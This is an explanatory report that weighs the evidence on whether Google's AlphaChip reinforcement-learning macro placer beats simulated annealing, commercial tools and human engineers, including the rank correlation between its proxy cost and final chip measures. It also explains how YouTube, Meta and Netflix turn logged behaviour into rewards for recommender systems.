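This doesn't show that 0.01 is the right weight, because the AlphaChip layout came from training with weights of 0.5, and training with other weights would have produced a different layout. When Cheng and colleagues retrained the system with three sets of weights on two older test designs, the estimated wire length varied by less than 5%. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean also argue that the weights need adjusting for old processes, because wiring becomes congested at lower densities in modern ones. But the same reversal occurs with the same two methods on a version of the processor in an academic 7-nanometre process.

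### Does a lower cost mean a better chip?

Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing how layouts ranked by proxy cost with how they ranked by each final measure. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of layout pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means the proxy does no better than chance.

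| Final measure | 15 layouts, 45 nm | 30 layouts, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 |
| Worst timing violation | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Total timing violation | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| Standard cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 |

Fifteen layouts make 105 pairs. A correlation of 0.257 means that in 66 of those pairs, the layout with the lower proxy cost also had less wire. It used less power in 55 pairs, barely more than half.

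Timing is the hardest to capture because a chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal allows, while the proxy adds up the lengths of all the wires. If a layout shortens 1,000 non-critical wires by one unit each and lengthens one timing-critical wire by 100 units, the total falls by 900 units, but the chip may miss its target clock speed. The formula does let engineers give timing-critical connections more weight.

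In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) object that the first study covered a single design in an outdated process and only layouts with a cost below 0.9, which excluded most of Cheng and colleagues' own results. They also point out that the correlations were mostly positive and that Nvidia researchers found that similar costs do track final measures. The 30-layout study addresses the complaint about the old process, but it again covers one design and caps the cost, this time at 1.0.

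Because of the ceiling, the studies cover only layouts with a low proxy cost. A proxy may separate terrible layouts from decent ones and still rank the decent ones poorly. In that case, early training improves the chip by eliminating the terrible layouts, while later training mostly improves the score. The studies can't measure the early benefit, but any extra training would take place in the low-cost range they cover.

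Even within that range, the answer depends on which layouts one compares. Cheng and colleagues also list nine repeated training runs on the 7-nanometre design. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs of these runs, the layout with the lower cost also had the smaller total timing violation, a far closer match than the 0.090 in the table. Both nine and thirty runs are small samples.

Goldie and colleagues argue that weak correlation is normal for a training target, as with language models, which learn by guessing the next word. The comparison holds if the proxy's errors are random, since a better proxy score then still means a better chip on average. But if the proxy consistently leaves something out, training can make the missing quantity worse to improve the score. A rank correlation doesn't distinguish the two cases. The results from Cheng and colleagues support the conclusion that improving an already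 good proxy score is not a dependable way to improve timing. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that relying on this proxy is not a sound way to design chips. Whether AlphaChip beats other methods is a separate dispute.

### Forbidden positions and requirements left for later

Some requirements are left out of the cost because the software prevents the agent from breaking them. Before each move in the 2020 version, a program ruled out every square where the next macro would overlap another, cover a reserved area or push local density above 60%. These requirements are action constraints, like the cap on a chiller's setpoint.

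Even when each move is checked, early macros can leave no legal square for a later one. Placing the largest macros first makes this less likely, and the released code gives a fixed penalty when it happens. Goldie and colleagues say they treat area as a hard constraint too, so the agent gains nothing from reducing it.

Google's system only penalizes congestion, so a layout with too much of it can still score well if its wires are short enough. *MaskPlace* (2022) describes another learned placement system, which sets a ceiling on congestion instead. As its developers lowered the ceiling on one test design from 60 to 10, the wires got longer, and below about 40 the system could hardly meet it. A ceiling gives a stronger guarantee than a penalty, but whoever sets it has to know which ceilings are achievable.

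After the agent has finished, a separate step sets the exact spacing by moving each macro to the nearest legal position. Training does not directly use timing or power.

### From layout to factory

The commercial tool provides the first outside check. It keeps the macros where they are, places the individual standard cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. It then reports timing, power, congestion and any violations of manufacturing rules. Mirhoseini and colleagues treated a layout as unusable if any signal was late by much more than 100 picoseconds or if congestion exceeded 1%.

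This check can reveal problems that the proxy doesn't measure. On one TPU block in the preprint, the learned layout used 12% less power than the engineers' layout, and its worst signal was 59 picoseconds late instead of 75. But its total timing violation, which the reward didn't penalize, was 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' layout.

The second check is the engineer who owns the block. Goldie says in the podcast that Google divides a TPU into dozens of blocks, each the responsibility of a person or small team who takes the blame if it fails. The owners made their own layouts with commercial tools and decided whether to use those or AlphaChip's. AlphaChip's layouts often looked strange, with macros in curves or rings, and she says they had to be better on every measure before an owner would accept one. The researchers showed the TPU team new data every week for about two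 years. A block owner who was unsure could keep the familiar layout, whereas operators of a cooling plant may learn to let an odd decision pass.

Google also ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and commercial software, using only the final measures. A panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method made each layout. Hiding the source was worthwhile because the curved layouts would have been easy to recognize. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip came first most often, but the comparison is internal and they have not published the layouts.

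Sign-off is the last set of checks between physical design and the factory. *Placement in Advanced Technology Nodes* (Yu, 2021), a set of university slides on the usual design process, lists three. One tests the layout against the factory's manufacturing rules, another confirms that the drawn circuit matches the intended one, and a third calculates whether signals arrive on time. Google has not described its own sign-off in the accounts of AlphaChip, but these checks apply to a finished design whatever method placed the macros.

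### Which chips contain the layouts

Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. They say these designs were sent to manufacture between August 2020 and October 2022. They also list seven layouts in Axion, Google's general-purpose data-centre processor, and other chips they cannot name. In the later podcast, Goldie says a fourth TPU generation has used the method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* confirms the three TPU generations and Axion, and says the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own products.

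For Google's chips, the only sources for all of this are the company and the people who built the system. The claim that the chips contain the layouts is credible because, as Goldie and colleagues point out, Google had little reason to risk an expensive product for a research paper. It is less clear how much the chips improved, since the only measure of improvement Google DeepMind charts for them is wirelength. The Decoder reports that the v5e's wirelength was 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. Google does not say how much faster or more efficient any finished chip became.

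### Sorting routines that anyone could test

AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, produced sorting routines, which are much easier to check than chip layouts. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats the search for a better routine as a single-player game. The resulting routines for very short lists went into the standard C++ library of LLVM, a public software project whose contributors review each other's changes.

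A program can test such a routine completely. Five different numbers can arrive in 120 orders, or 541 if some may be equal. A routine that only compares and moves numbers performs the same steps on any two lists whose numbers are ordered the same way, so 541 tests are enough to show whether it works for all lists of five. The routines are also short enough for a reviewer to read one instruction at a time. Speed is less certain because it depends on the processor and the data, but anyone can time the old and new versions on their own machine, and the library can restore the old one if the new one isn't fast enough.

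Chip layouts have no comparable list of tests. The commercial tool predicts timing and power from models of the manufacturing process, and the final confirmation comes when the chip returns from the factory. Mirhoseini describes the first working chip as a big milestone for the project, because a mistake the AI had missed could have been extremely costly.

### When the check repeats the training score

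The commercial tool is a useful check on AlphaChip because it measures things that the reward left out. That advantage disappears if people use the proxy to choose which layouts the tool examines. Training produces thousands of layouts, and the obvious choice is to send only the one that scores best on the proxy. In the four-core processor example, with weights of 0.5, this rule would have rejected the human layout before anyone could learn from the tool that it had less wire and far smaller timing violations. Sending ten different layouts that score well on the proxy would take more computing, but the tool can process them in parallel, and engineers could then make the final choice based on timing and power.

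Google DeepMind's wirelength chart has a similar weakness. AlphaChip was trained partly to reduce wirelength, so a reduction shows that the training worked but is only indirect evidence of a better chip.

Sign-off has a different limitation. It only passes or fails a layout, so it can stop a chip that would not work, but a chip that uses 2% more power than necessary can pass every test. Finding that waste requires a second layout of the same block for comparison, and at Google the block owners made their own. Google DeepMind says AlphaChip replaces weeks or months of human effort with hours of computing. Engineers save that time only if they stop making layouts by hand, which leaves the block owner without an independent layout for comparison.

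## Why do experts disagree about whether the chip layout system worked?

Google's engineers could compare an AlphaChip layout with one of their own before choosing between them, but the company has published few of these comparisons. So outside researchers have had to test Google's released code on public chip designs, where it has usually done worse than older methods. AlphaChip's developers reply that these researchers ran the code badly and on the wrong kinds of chips.

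### The claim in *Nature*

The dispute began in *Nature*, where Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They tested it on five TPU blocks against layouts that engineers had made with a commercial tool, and against RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components apart as if they were electric charges. The results fit "comparable" better than "superior". AlphaChip had the smallest worst-case timing violation on all five blocks, but compared with the engineers' layouts, it used less wire on three blocks and less power on three, and had a smaller total timing violation on two.

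The six hours do not include 48 hours of pre-training or the time a commercial tool needs to place the standard cells afterwards, although a company can reuse the pre-training.

The article also claimed an advantage over simulated annealing, a method that engineers used widely in the 1980s and 1990s. An annealing program starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the score and, early on, some that worsen it, which lets it escape layouts that no single change would improve. It needs no training and can optimize the same proxy cost as AlphaChip. Much of the later argument is about whether AlphaChip beats a well-built version of this program.

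### Internal doubts, an investigation and a lawsuit

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at the software vendor Synopsys, wrote the most hostile account, *The False Dawn* (2023). He reports that Google researchers assigned to check the claims disputed them well before the team submitted the article. A second Google team and outside co-authors, including Markov, then wrote *Stronger Baselines*. *Stronger Baselines* gave annealing more kinds of move, compared it with AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits, and concluded that annealing usually won.

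Google declined to publish the paper. According to Goldie and colleagues, a company review committee found that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee scripts that produced far better AlphaChip results, which beat the stronger annealing. Outsiders can't check either side's results on the TPU blocks because Google has not released the blocks.

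In March 2022 Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager who had helped evaluate the project and had co-written the critical paper. Chatterjee sued in May. The *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) alleges that Google made fraudulent statements about the method. In a sworn declaration cited by Goldie and colleagues, a Google investigator said that Chatterjee suspected fraud but admitted he had no evidence of it. Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reports that a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the wrongful-termination and whistleblower claims. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The accounts that Markov and AlphaChip's developers published in November 2024 mention no verdict or settlement.

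Google released code in January 2022, and Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published the first outside assessment in early 2023. That September, *Nature* warned readers that the article's performance claims were in question. After an investigation and a second round of peer review, it removed the warning in September 2024 and published the authors' addendum. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as finding "little that actually needs correcting". Markov (2024) objects in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the addendum offers results on one more secret TPU block and resolves none of the major concerns. *Nature* was deciding whether the article needed correcting, and it did not publish a new comparison with other methods.

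Google also released a set of pre-trained weights in 2024, so outsiders no longer had to train from scratch. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean published their reply to the critics that November. Cheng and colleagues then tested the released weights, and a peer-reviewed engineering journal accepted their updated assessment in December 2025.

Most of the people involved have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded a chip-design company. Markov's meta-analysis relies on *Stronger Baselines* as one of two separate evaluations, and Goldie and colleagues complain that the meta-analysis does not disclose his part in writing that paper. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the San Diego assessments, helped develop RePlAce, supervised Markov's doctorate and, according to Markov, was a reviewer of the *Nature* article. These ties make results that others can rerun more valuable, though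 they don't make anyone's measurements wrong.

### Two rounds of outside tests

For the 2023 assessment, Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch on three open processor designs with 133, 220 and 324 macros. They laid out each design in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre process, for six tests. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four tests and used less wire in five, while AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation in four. Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measures for the two larger designs. Annealing also had the lower proxy cost on each of 17 older public circuits.

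In the updated assessment, Cheng and colleagues added an academic 7-nanometre process, which brought the total to nine tests, and started AlphaChip from Google's weights. They also improved the annealing program, which now runs 80 searches at once and, nine times during a run, replaces the weaker searches with copies of the best eight. The commercial competitor was a macro placer from Cadence, which sells chip-design software. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how many tests each alternative won against pre-trained AlphaChip.

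| Alternative | Less wire | Less power | Smaller total timing violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9, one tie | 4 of 9 |
| Cadence's placer | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

(Cheng and colleagues write that AlphaChip beat annealing on total timing violation in six tests, but their own figures give five.)

The evidence is strongest on wire, where Cadence's layouts used 9% to 34% less than AlphaChip's. AlphaChip and annealing are about level on timing, but timing varies so much between runs that a single result means little. The nine tests use three designs between them, so they are less informative than tests on nine unrelated chips would be.

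Cadence's placer may have had an advantage, because Cadence's software had refined the circuit before the comparison around macro positions produced by the placer, and also routed every layout. Such an advantage can't explain AlphaChip's losses to the human experts or to simulated annealing.

AlphaChip also took much longer and cost much more to run. For the four-core processor in the 45-nanometre process, it took 64 hours on eight graphics processors and five other servers. Annealing took 11 hours on one server, and Cadence's placer took about 20 minutes. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and annealing about $36. Their equipment trained AlphaChip about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's had, so the run would have been shorter at Google, but the gap would still be large.

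*Updates Spark Uproar*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, reports another comparison by Patrick Madden of Binghamton University. Madden estimates that AlphaChip needs 35% more wire than RePlAce, averaged over 18 designs, and that annealing needs 17% more than RePlAce. Madden took the AlphaChip results from the San Diego team, so this is a second analysis of the same runs, not a separate replication.

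All these tests concern one method for one step of chip design. They aren't evidence about other uses of AI in the field, such as OpenAI's use of its language models to improve circuits, which it reported in November 2026.

### Did the outsiders run AlphaChip properly?

Goldie and colleagues mainly object that the 2023 assessment left out pre-training. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had not been trained on any games of Go. The updated results partly support this objection. For the four-core processor in the 45-nanometre process, AlphaChip used 47.8 metres of wire when trained from scratch and 33.2 metres when it started from Google's weights. On one of the 7-nanometre tests, training from scratch failed, while training from the weights worked. But for the four-core processor, annealing used only 28.9 metres and Cadence's placer used 23.1. AlphaChip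 still lost most comparisons when Cheng and colleagues started it from Google's weights.

Cheng and colleagues do not list pre-training as a remaining gap, but their experiments don't fully support this. The Decoder reports that Google recommends pre-training on a customer's own blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried this with seven altered copies of a design, made by flipping the layout or shifting the connections around its edge, and got worse results than with Google's weights. A company that revises the same blocks for years has better training material than flipped copies. Markov (2024) cites a later paper by members of the AlphaChip team in which pre-training on earlier versions of a design improved quality slightly, while pre-training on varied TPU blocks only saved time. AlphaChip may therefore be most useful for revisions, but nobody outside Google has tested it on a real series of revisions.

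The complaints about computing power and early stopping have clearer answers. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues used 26 programs to collect training experience, compared with the *Nature* team's 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16. Goldie and colleagues also showed that training on four of the test designs had stopped early or become unstable. For the update, Cheng and colleagues ran 256 of the collection programs and allowed twice the recommended number of training rounds. They still used eight graphics processors, a setup that Google engineers had recommended in an earlier paper.

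They also tested their setup on the one 7-nanometre design that Google has made public. AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's own published run, so poor training is unlikely to explain its other results. Annealing reached 0.750. Compared with AlphaChip, annealing used 14% less wire and Cadence's placer used 21% less. The wire figures are estimates made before routing, because Google's files lack the information needed for a full layout.

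Cheng and colleagues found that two training runs with the same design, machine and random seed could end differently, with one learning normally and the other failing. They could not find the cause, but Google's engineers may know how to avoid the problem.

### Are the test chips like Google's?

Goldie and colleagues also objected to the use of older 45- and 12-nanometre processes in the tests. The 7-nanometre tests weaken this objection, because AlphaChip did no better against Cadence or the human experts in those tests. The comparison with annealing also depends less on the process, because both methods optimise the same proxy cost. If that cost is poorly suited to older chips, both methods should do worse.

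The dispute also concerns block size. According to the *Nature* addendum, Google has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of Google's public design to make one with 532 macros. On this design, AlphaChip took 189 hours and annealing took ten, and the estimated wire length was 12% shorter in the annealing layout.

However, a processor copied four times differs from a TPU block. Google's blocks may have a structure that suits AlphaChip, particularly after it has trained on 20 similar blocks. The updated assessment can't determine whether they do, because Google has not released the blocks or basic facts about them, such as how many macros each contains.

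### Starting positions and secret data

The *Nature* article did not mention that Google's software used approximate component positions from a commercial tool to help sort the standard cells into clusters before AlphaChip started. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues gave all components the same position instead, and AlphaChip's layouts became worse. Its layouts used 7% to 10% less wire with the commercial tool's positions. Markov took this as evidence that AlphaChip had depended on undisclosed help from commercial software.

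Goldie and colleagues reply that stacking everything on one point produces useless clusters, which is different from doing without the positions. When they skipped the step entirely on a newer TPU block, wire length fell by 0.8%. A reader pointed out in a comment below the *Communications of the ACM* article that this block was sparsely filled, so a bad layout may have been hard to produce. But Cheng and colleagues repeated their own test in the 7-nanometre process and found no benefit from the positions, with AlphaChip using 5% less wire without them. Both sides' newest results suggest that the positions matter little, though each result covers only one design. The original article should still have mentioned the positions.

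Unreleased material is a problem on both sides. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit files behind the 2023 results on 45-nanometre designs and never received them. The updated assessment includes public files and scripts for its 45- and 7-nanometre tests, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results. Google has released its learning code, but it supplies only compiled versions of the programs that calculate the proxy cost and place the standard cells. It has not released the annealing program from the *Nature* comparison or the TPU blocks used for training and testing.

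Markov suspects that some of Google's test blocks closely resembled its training blocks. If so, the *Nature* results would overstate how well AlphaChip handles unfamiliar chips. The updated assessment doesn't have this weakness, because any overlap between Google's training data and the public designs would have helped AlphaChip, which still lost most of the comparisons.

### Google's contrary evidence

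Google's best evidence against the critics is its blind comparison from 2020. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, luck would produce a split as uneven as 13 to 4 only about 5% of the time. But Google has not published the tools' settings or how long people spent tuning each method. Goldie and colleagues say the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons. One vendor, Cadence, has since allowed researchers to publish the scripts behind their own comparisons.

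Goldie and colleagues also argue that Cheng's team used commercial software that was released years after AlphaChip and might have copied its ideas. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ran two versions of Cadence's placer from before the *Nature* article on one 7-nanometre design. Each used about 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip, although AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation. Newer software therefore does not explain why Cadence's placer used less wire on this design.

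The two sets of results could both be correct, because a method can outperform other methods on designs like those it trained on and still do worse than them on other designs. Google tested AlphaChip on the family of blocks it had trained on, and the San Diego team tested it on processors that others had designed. The *Nature* article's broader claims about learning to lay out new chips in general need evidence from designs of the second kind. *Communications of the ACM* asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results but received none. Goldie and colleagues point to earlier tests on one public processor and on a set of contest designs from 2015, but according to Markov, each of the contest designs has only a few macros.

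### What production use shows

Engineers use an AlphaChip layout in a TPU when they consider it good enough and prefer it to the other layouts available. Their choice doesn't show how well a strong annealing program would have done on the same block unless someone ran one.

Repeated runs in the updated assessment show that an incomplete comparison can make a method seem useful. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the smallest processor in the 7-nanometre process and ran annealing ten times.

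| Source of layouts | Average total timing violation | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, nine runs | 160 ns | 60 ns |
| Human expert, one layout | 82 ns | 82 ns |
| Annealing, ten runs | 94 ns | 37 ns |

An engineer who tested the human layout and all nine AlphaChip layouts for timing could reasonably choose the AlphaChip layout with 60 nanoseconds, and Google could truthfully report that AlphaChip had beaten a human expert. But if the engineer had also had the annealing layouts, they would have chosen the one with 37 nanoseconds. AlphaChip's average was also much worse than the human result, so its success here depends on having many attempts and a reliable final test.

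Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip layouts on less critical blocks because companies like to use their own tools. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, and they are probably right that Google would not knowingly accept worse chips. But a company can choose carefully among the layouts it has and still not learn that a method that needs less computation would have produced better ones.

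### A comparison that could settle it

The most informative test would keep Google's design process the same and replace only the reinforcement learning agent with annealing. Both methods would optimize the same proxy cost, with the same amount of computing and expert help with tuning. A share of AlphaChip's pre-training would count towards its computing. If the final layouts were equally good, the learned agent would be adding nothing. Cadence's placer and human designers would also lay out the same blocks, with their computing and working hours recorded.

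Someone other than the competing teams should choose the blocks before any method runs, and the results should cover all of them. Some blocks should be new to AlphaChip and others revisions of blocks in its training data, with separate results for each group, because the two sides' evidence differs most on this point. Each automatic method should run several times on each block. After full routing, engineers could rank the layouts without knowing the source of each, as Google's engineers did in 2020.

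An outside auditor could supervise the test inside Google and release only relative figures, such as 4% less power than the human layout, so Google would not have to publish its designs. Cheng and colleagues already report their 12-nanometre results in relative terms to protect the manufacturer's secrets.

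## How do recommender systems turn user satisfaction into a reward?

Chip designers can eventually measure the power and timing that AlphaChip's proxy cost approximated, but no instrument measures whether someone is glad to have watched a video. A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person, can learn only from records of behaviour, such as clicks, minutes watched, thumbs-up and return visits, so engineers have to construct a reward from those records. YouTube, Meta and Netflix have published accounts of this work, but they describe the algorithms in much more detail than the contents of the rewards.

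### YouTube's nominator

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel et al., 2019) describes a policy that picks from millions of videos. The policy is one of many programs, called nominators, that propose candidates. A separate ranking model then scores all the candidates and selects what appears on the homepage or beside the video someone is watching.

The state summarizes what a person has watched, along with the device, the page and the time. The reward for a recommended video is zero if the person doesn't click it, and otherwise reflects "different user activities". The return is the sum of rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. Chen and colleagues mention clicks and watch time as signs of satisfaction, but they don't publish the reward formula. They judge their results mainly by watch time.

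A recommendation that starts an evening of viewing can therefore have a higher return than one that leads to a single video. The return does not change if the viewer regrets the evening the next morning or stops using YouTube a month later.

### Learning from other systems' choices

The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a choice more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. It assumes that the policy being trained made that choice. Most of the choices in YouTube's logs were made by other systems that nominate videos or by older versions of the policy. Videos that were frequently recommended by these systems had more chances to earn rewards, so a policy trained on the raw logs would favour them because they had been shown more.

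The correction is the same idea that Facebook's Horizon uses to evaluate a new policy on old records, but here it enters the training:

$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} \; R \; \nabla \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Here π is the probability that the new policy recommends video *a* in state *s*, β is the probability that the old mix of systems did so, and *R* is the return. The last factor is the direction to adjust the network to make it more likely to recommend the video. The ratio π/β is called the importance weight.

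Suppose that the log holds 100,000 recommendations, and that returns are in minutes.

| | Music video | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems' probability, β | 2% | 0.1% |
| New policy's probability, π | 1% | 0.4% |
| Importance weight | 0.5 | 4 |
| Times in the log | 2,000 | 100 |
| Return each time | 30 | 20 |
| Total, unweighted | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| Total, weighted | 30,000 | 8,000 |

The weights reduce the music video's influence from 30 times the lecture's to 3.75 times, the ratio that would have resulted if the policy had made all 100,000 recommendations itself.

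Chen and colleagues also ran a small simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system favoured the worst items. By their formula, an uncorrected learner ends up favouring the items worth 5 and 6 points and chooses the best item less than 5% of the time. The corrected learner settled on the best item.

Facebook could log the probability of each decision, but YouTube could not, because the team didn't control many of the other nominators and some of them always made the same choice in the same state. YouTube's network therefore has a second output that learns to estimate this probability, β, from the log. If the estimate is far too low, the weight is far too high, and a single lucky record could dominate the training. The team capped the weight at about 20 (e³). When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52%.

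### The top-K factor

A nominator also has to propose many videos at once. The corrected update is right for a policy that recommends one video, and it keeps raising the probability of the best one until nothing is left for the second best. Chen and colleagues therefore train on the chance that a video appears anywhere in a set of *K* draws, which is 1 − (1 − π)^K. This multiplies the update by

$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

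With *K* = 16, the value YouTube used, the factor works out as follows.

| Probability per draw, π | Chance of appearing in the set | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6% | 15.1 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

Training promotes the lecture in the earlier example, at 0.4%, about 15 times as strongly as it otherwise would. A video at 30% is already almost certain to be in the set, so training practically stops promoting it and other videos can gain. The derivation assumes that a viewer interacts with at most one video in the set and that each video's return doesn't depend on the others.

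### More watch time, fewer videos

The team tested each change on live traffic, against whatever version was then in production.

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomized recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K factor | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The randomization in the first row was limited to videos the policy already rated highly, because choosing uniformly among millions of videos would have produced inappropriate recommendations.

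Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more, although watch time had not changed. In the next experiment, with the top-K factor, people viewed fewer videos but spent about 1% longer on each, and Chen and colleagues counted the rise in watch time as the improvement. People may have found videos that suited them better, or just longer ones. Chen and colleagues may have been right in either experiment, but their two interpretations together leave it unclear which result would have counted as a loss of satisfaction.

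Chen and colleagues say they looked at various other metrics during the tests, but they report no guardrail metric for quality or safety. The tests are good evidence that the new algorithm optimized the reward more effectively. They don't show whether the reward was a good one, because the old and new versions in each experiment trained on the same reward.

### The value of a page

YouTube also tested a method that estimates long-term value explicitly. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, call a page of recommendations a slate. Choosing 10 videos from 100 candidates allows about 17 trillion slates, too many to evaluate one by one. Their method, SlateQ, estimates a long-term value for each video and combines them:

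$$\text{value of slate} = \sum_i P(\text{viewer picks } i \mid \text{slate}) \times \text{long-term value of } i$$

The probability that a viewer picks a video depends on what else is on the page. In a simple choice model, each option, including picking nothing, has an appeal, and the viewer picks it with probability proportional to that appeal. Suppose a funny clip has an appeal of 4 and a long-term value of 5 minutes, a lecture has 2 and 30 minutes, a concert has 2 and 12 minutes, and picking nothing has an appeal of 4 and no value. A page with the clip and the lecture gets a click 60% of the time and has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 minutes. Replacing the clip with the concert lowers the click rate to 50% but raises the expected value to 0.25 × 30 + 0.25 × 12 = 10.5 minutes. A recommender that maximized clicks would show the clip, which draws viewers away from the lecture.

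In a live experiment on the YouTube homepage, Ie and colleagues estimated long-term values under the existing recommender and then chose slates by those values, a method called one-step policy improvement. It reuses most of the existing software and stays fairly close to a system whose behaviour is known. They report significant gains in engagement over short-sighted recommendations, and engagement is also what their reward measures.

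Assigning no value to a user choosing nothing is a mistake on a site where people can find videos in several places, because someone who ignores the suggestions beside a video may go to the homepage and find something better. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later YouTube system, this one at the ranking stage, that subtracts the value of what the person would go on to do after ignoring the page. The remainder is called lift.

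For example, suppose that someone who ignores the page goes on to 20 minutes of satisfying viewing elsewhere on YouTube. Clicking video A would bring the total to 24 minutes, and clicking video B would bring it to 30, but the chance of a click is 30% for A and 15% for B. Video A scores higher if the chance of a click is multiplied by the total (7.2 to 4.5), but B scores higher if it is multiplied by the lift over the original 20 minutes (1.5 to 1.2).

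When the team removed the subtraction in a live test, the satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The ranking had shifted toward recommendations that got credit for viewing that would have happened anyway. This is an error of scope, and a dashboard covering only the watch page would have shown the change as an improvement.

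### Long-term value in Meta's auctions

Advertising adds a third party with its own interests. In an auction-based recommender, bidders compete for each place on a person's screen, and the software awards it based on the expected immediate return. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2023) adds an estimate of how each recommendation affects the person's later behaviour. The system learns this estimate by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next reward and the estimate for the following state, so training does not have to wait for the final outcome. Like SlateQ's live test, the method takes one improvement step from the existing system.

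The designers have to decide how far this estimate can override the bids. In a made-up example, ad A is worth 10 points now and 1 later, and ad B is worth 9 now and 4 later. If later points count half, B wins by 11 to 10.5. If they count a fifth, A wins by 10.2 to 9.8. Raising the weight on later points makes the result depend more on a model's forecast about the user and moves it further from the auction that bidders expect.

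Zhu and colleagues' method improved long-term engagement metrics in an online A/B test on a system that handles billions of impressions a day. They use conversions as their proxy for engagement, meaning actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases or sign-ups. A rise in conversions over a longer period is a better sign of satisfaction than an immediate click, but conversions are primarily what advertisers pay for, and people can buy more without being more satisfied.

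### Netflix's reward engineering

Netflix has a more natural long-term measure of satisfaction in retention, since dissatisfied members can cancel. But a subscription lasts for months and covers hundreds of recommendations, so a renewal is very weak evidence about any one of them. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) say in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* that optimizing for retention alone is impractical. They look for a proxy reward that is aligned with long-term satisfaction and also sensitive to individual recommendations.

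Netflix treats each visit as a contextual bandit problem, which doesn't add up later rewards as YouTube's return does. The reward for the present recommendation therefore has to account for every future outcome Netflix cares about.

The simplest proxy for satisfaction is 1 if the member plays the title and 0 otherwise, but optimizing this too hard promotes clickbait. A richer proxy also counts whether the member finished the title and gave it a thumbs-up. To revise its proxy, Netflix forms a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates satisfaction, writes it into a new reward, trains a new policy on that reward, and runs an A/B test against the old policy. The test uses metrics of long-term satisfaction that are too slow or too noisy to train on, so Netflix can reject a proxy that had seemed sensible.

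Much of the feedback arrives late or never. A member may watch ten minutes of a series today and finish it in five weeks, and many people never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Waiting five weeks would leave the policy out of date, especially about new titles, so Netflix predicts the missing feedback. Suppose a play is worth 0.2, finishing 0.5 and a thumbs-up 0.3. If a member has started the series and a model predicts a 60% chance of finishing and a 20% chance of a thumbs-up, the reward is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.56. The prediction improves as the member watches more episodes. Pan and colleagues concede that this adds no new information, because the model only has the behaviour seen so far, but they argue that people can reason more easily about "finished it and liked it" than about a complicated function of early viewing patterns.

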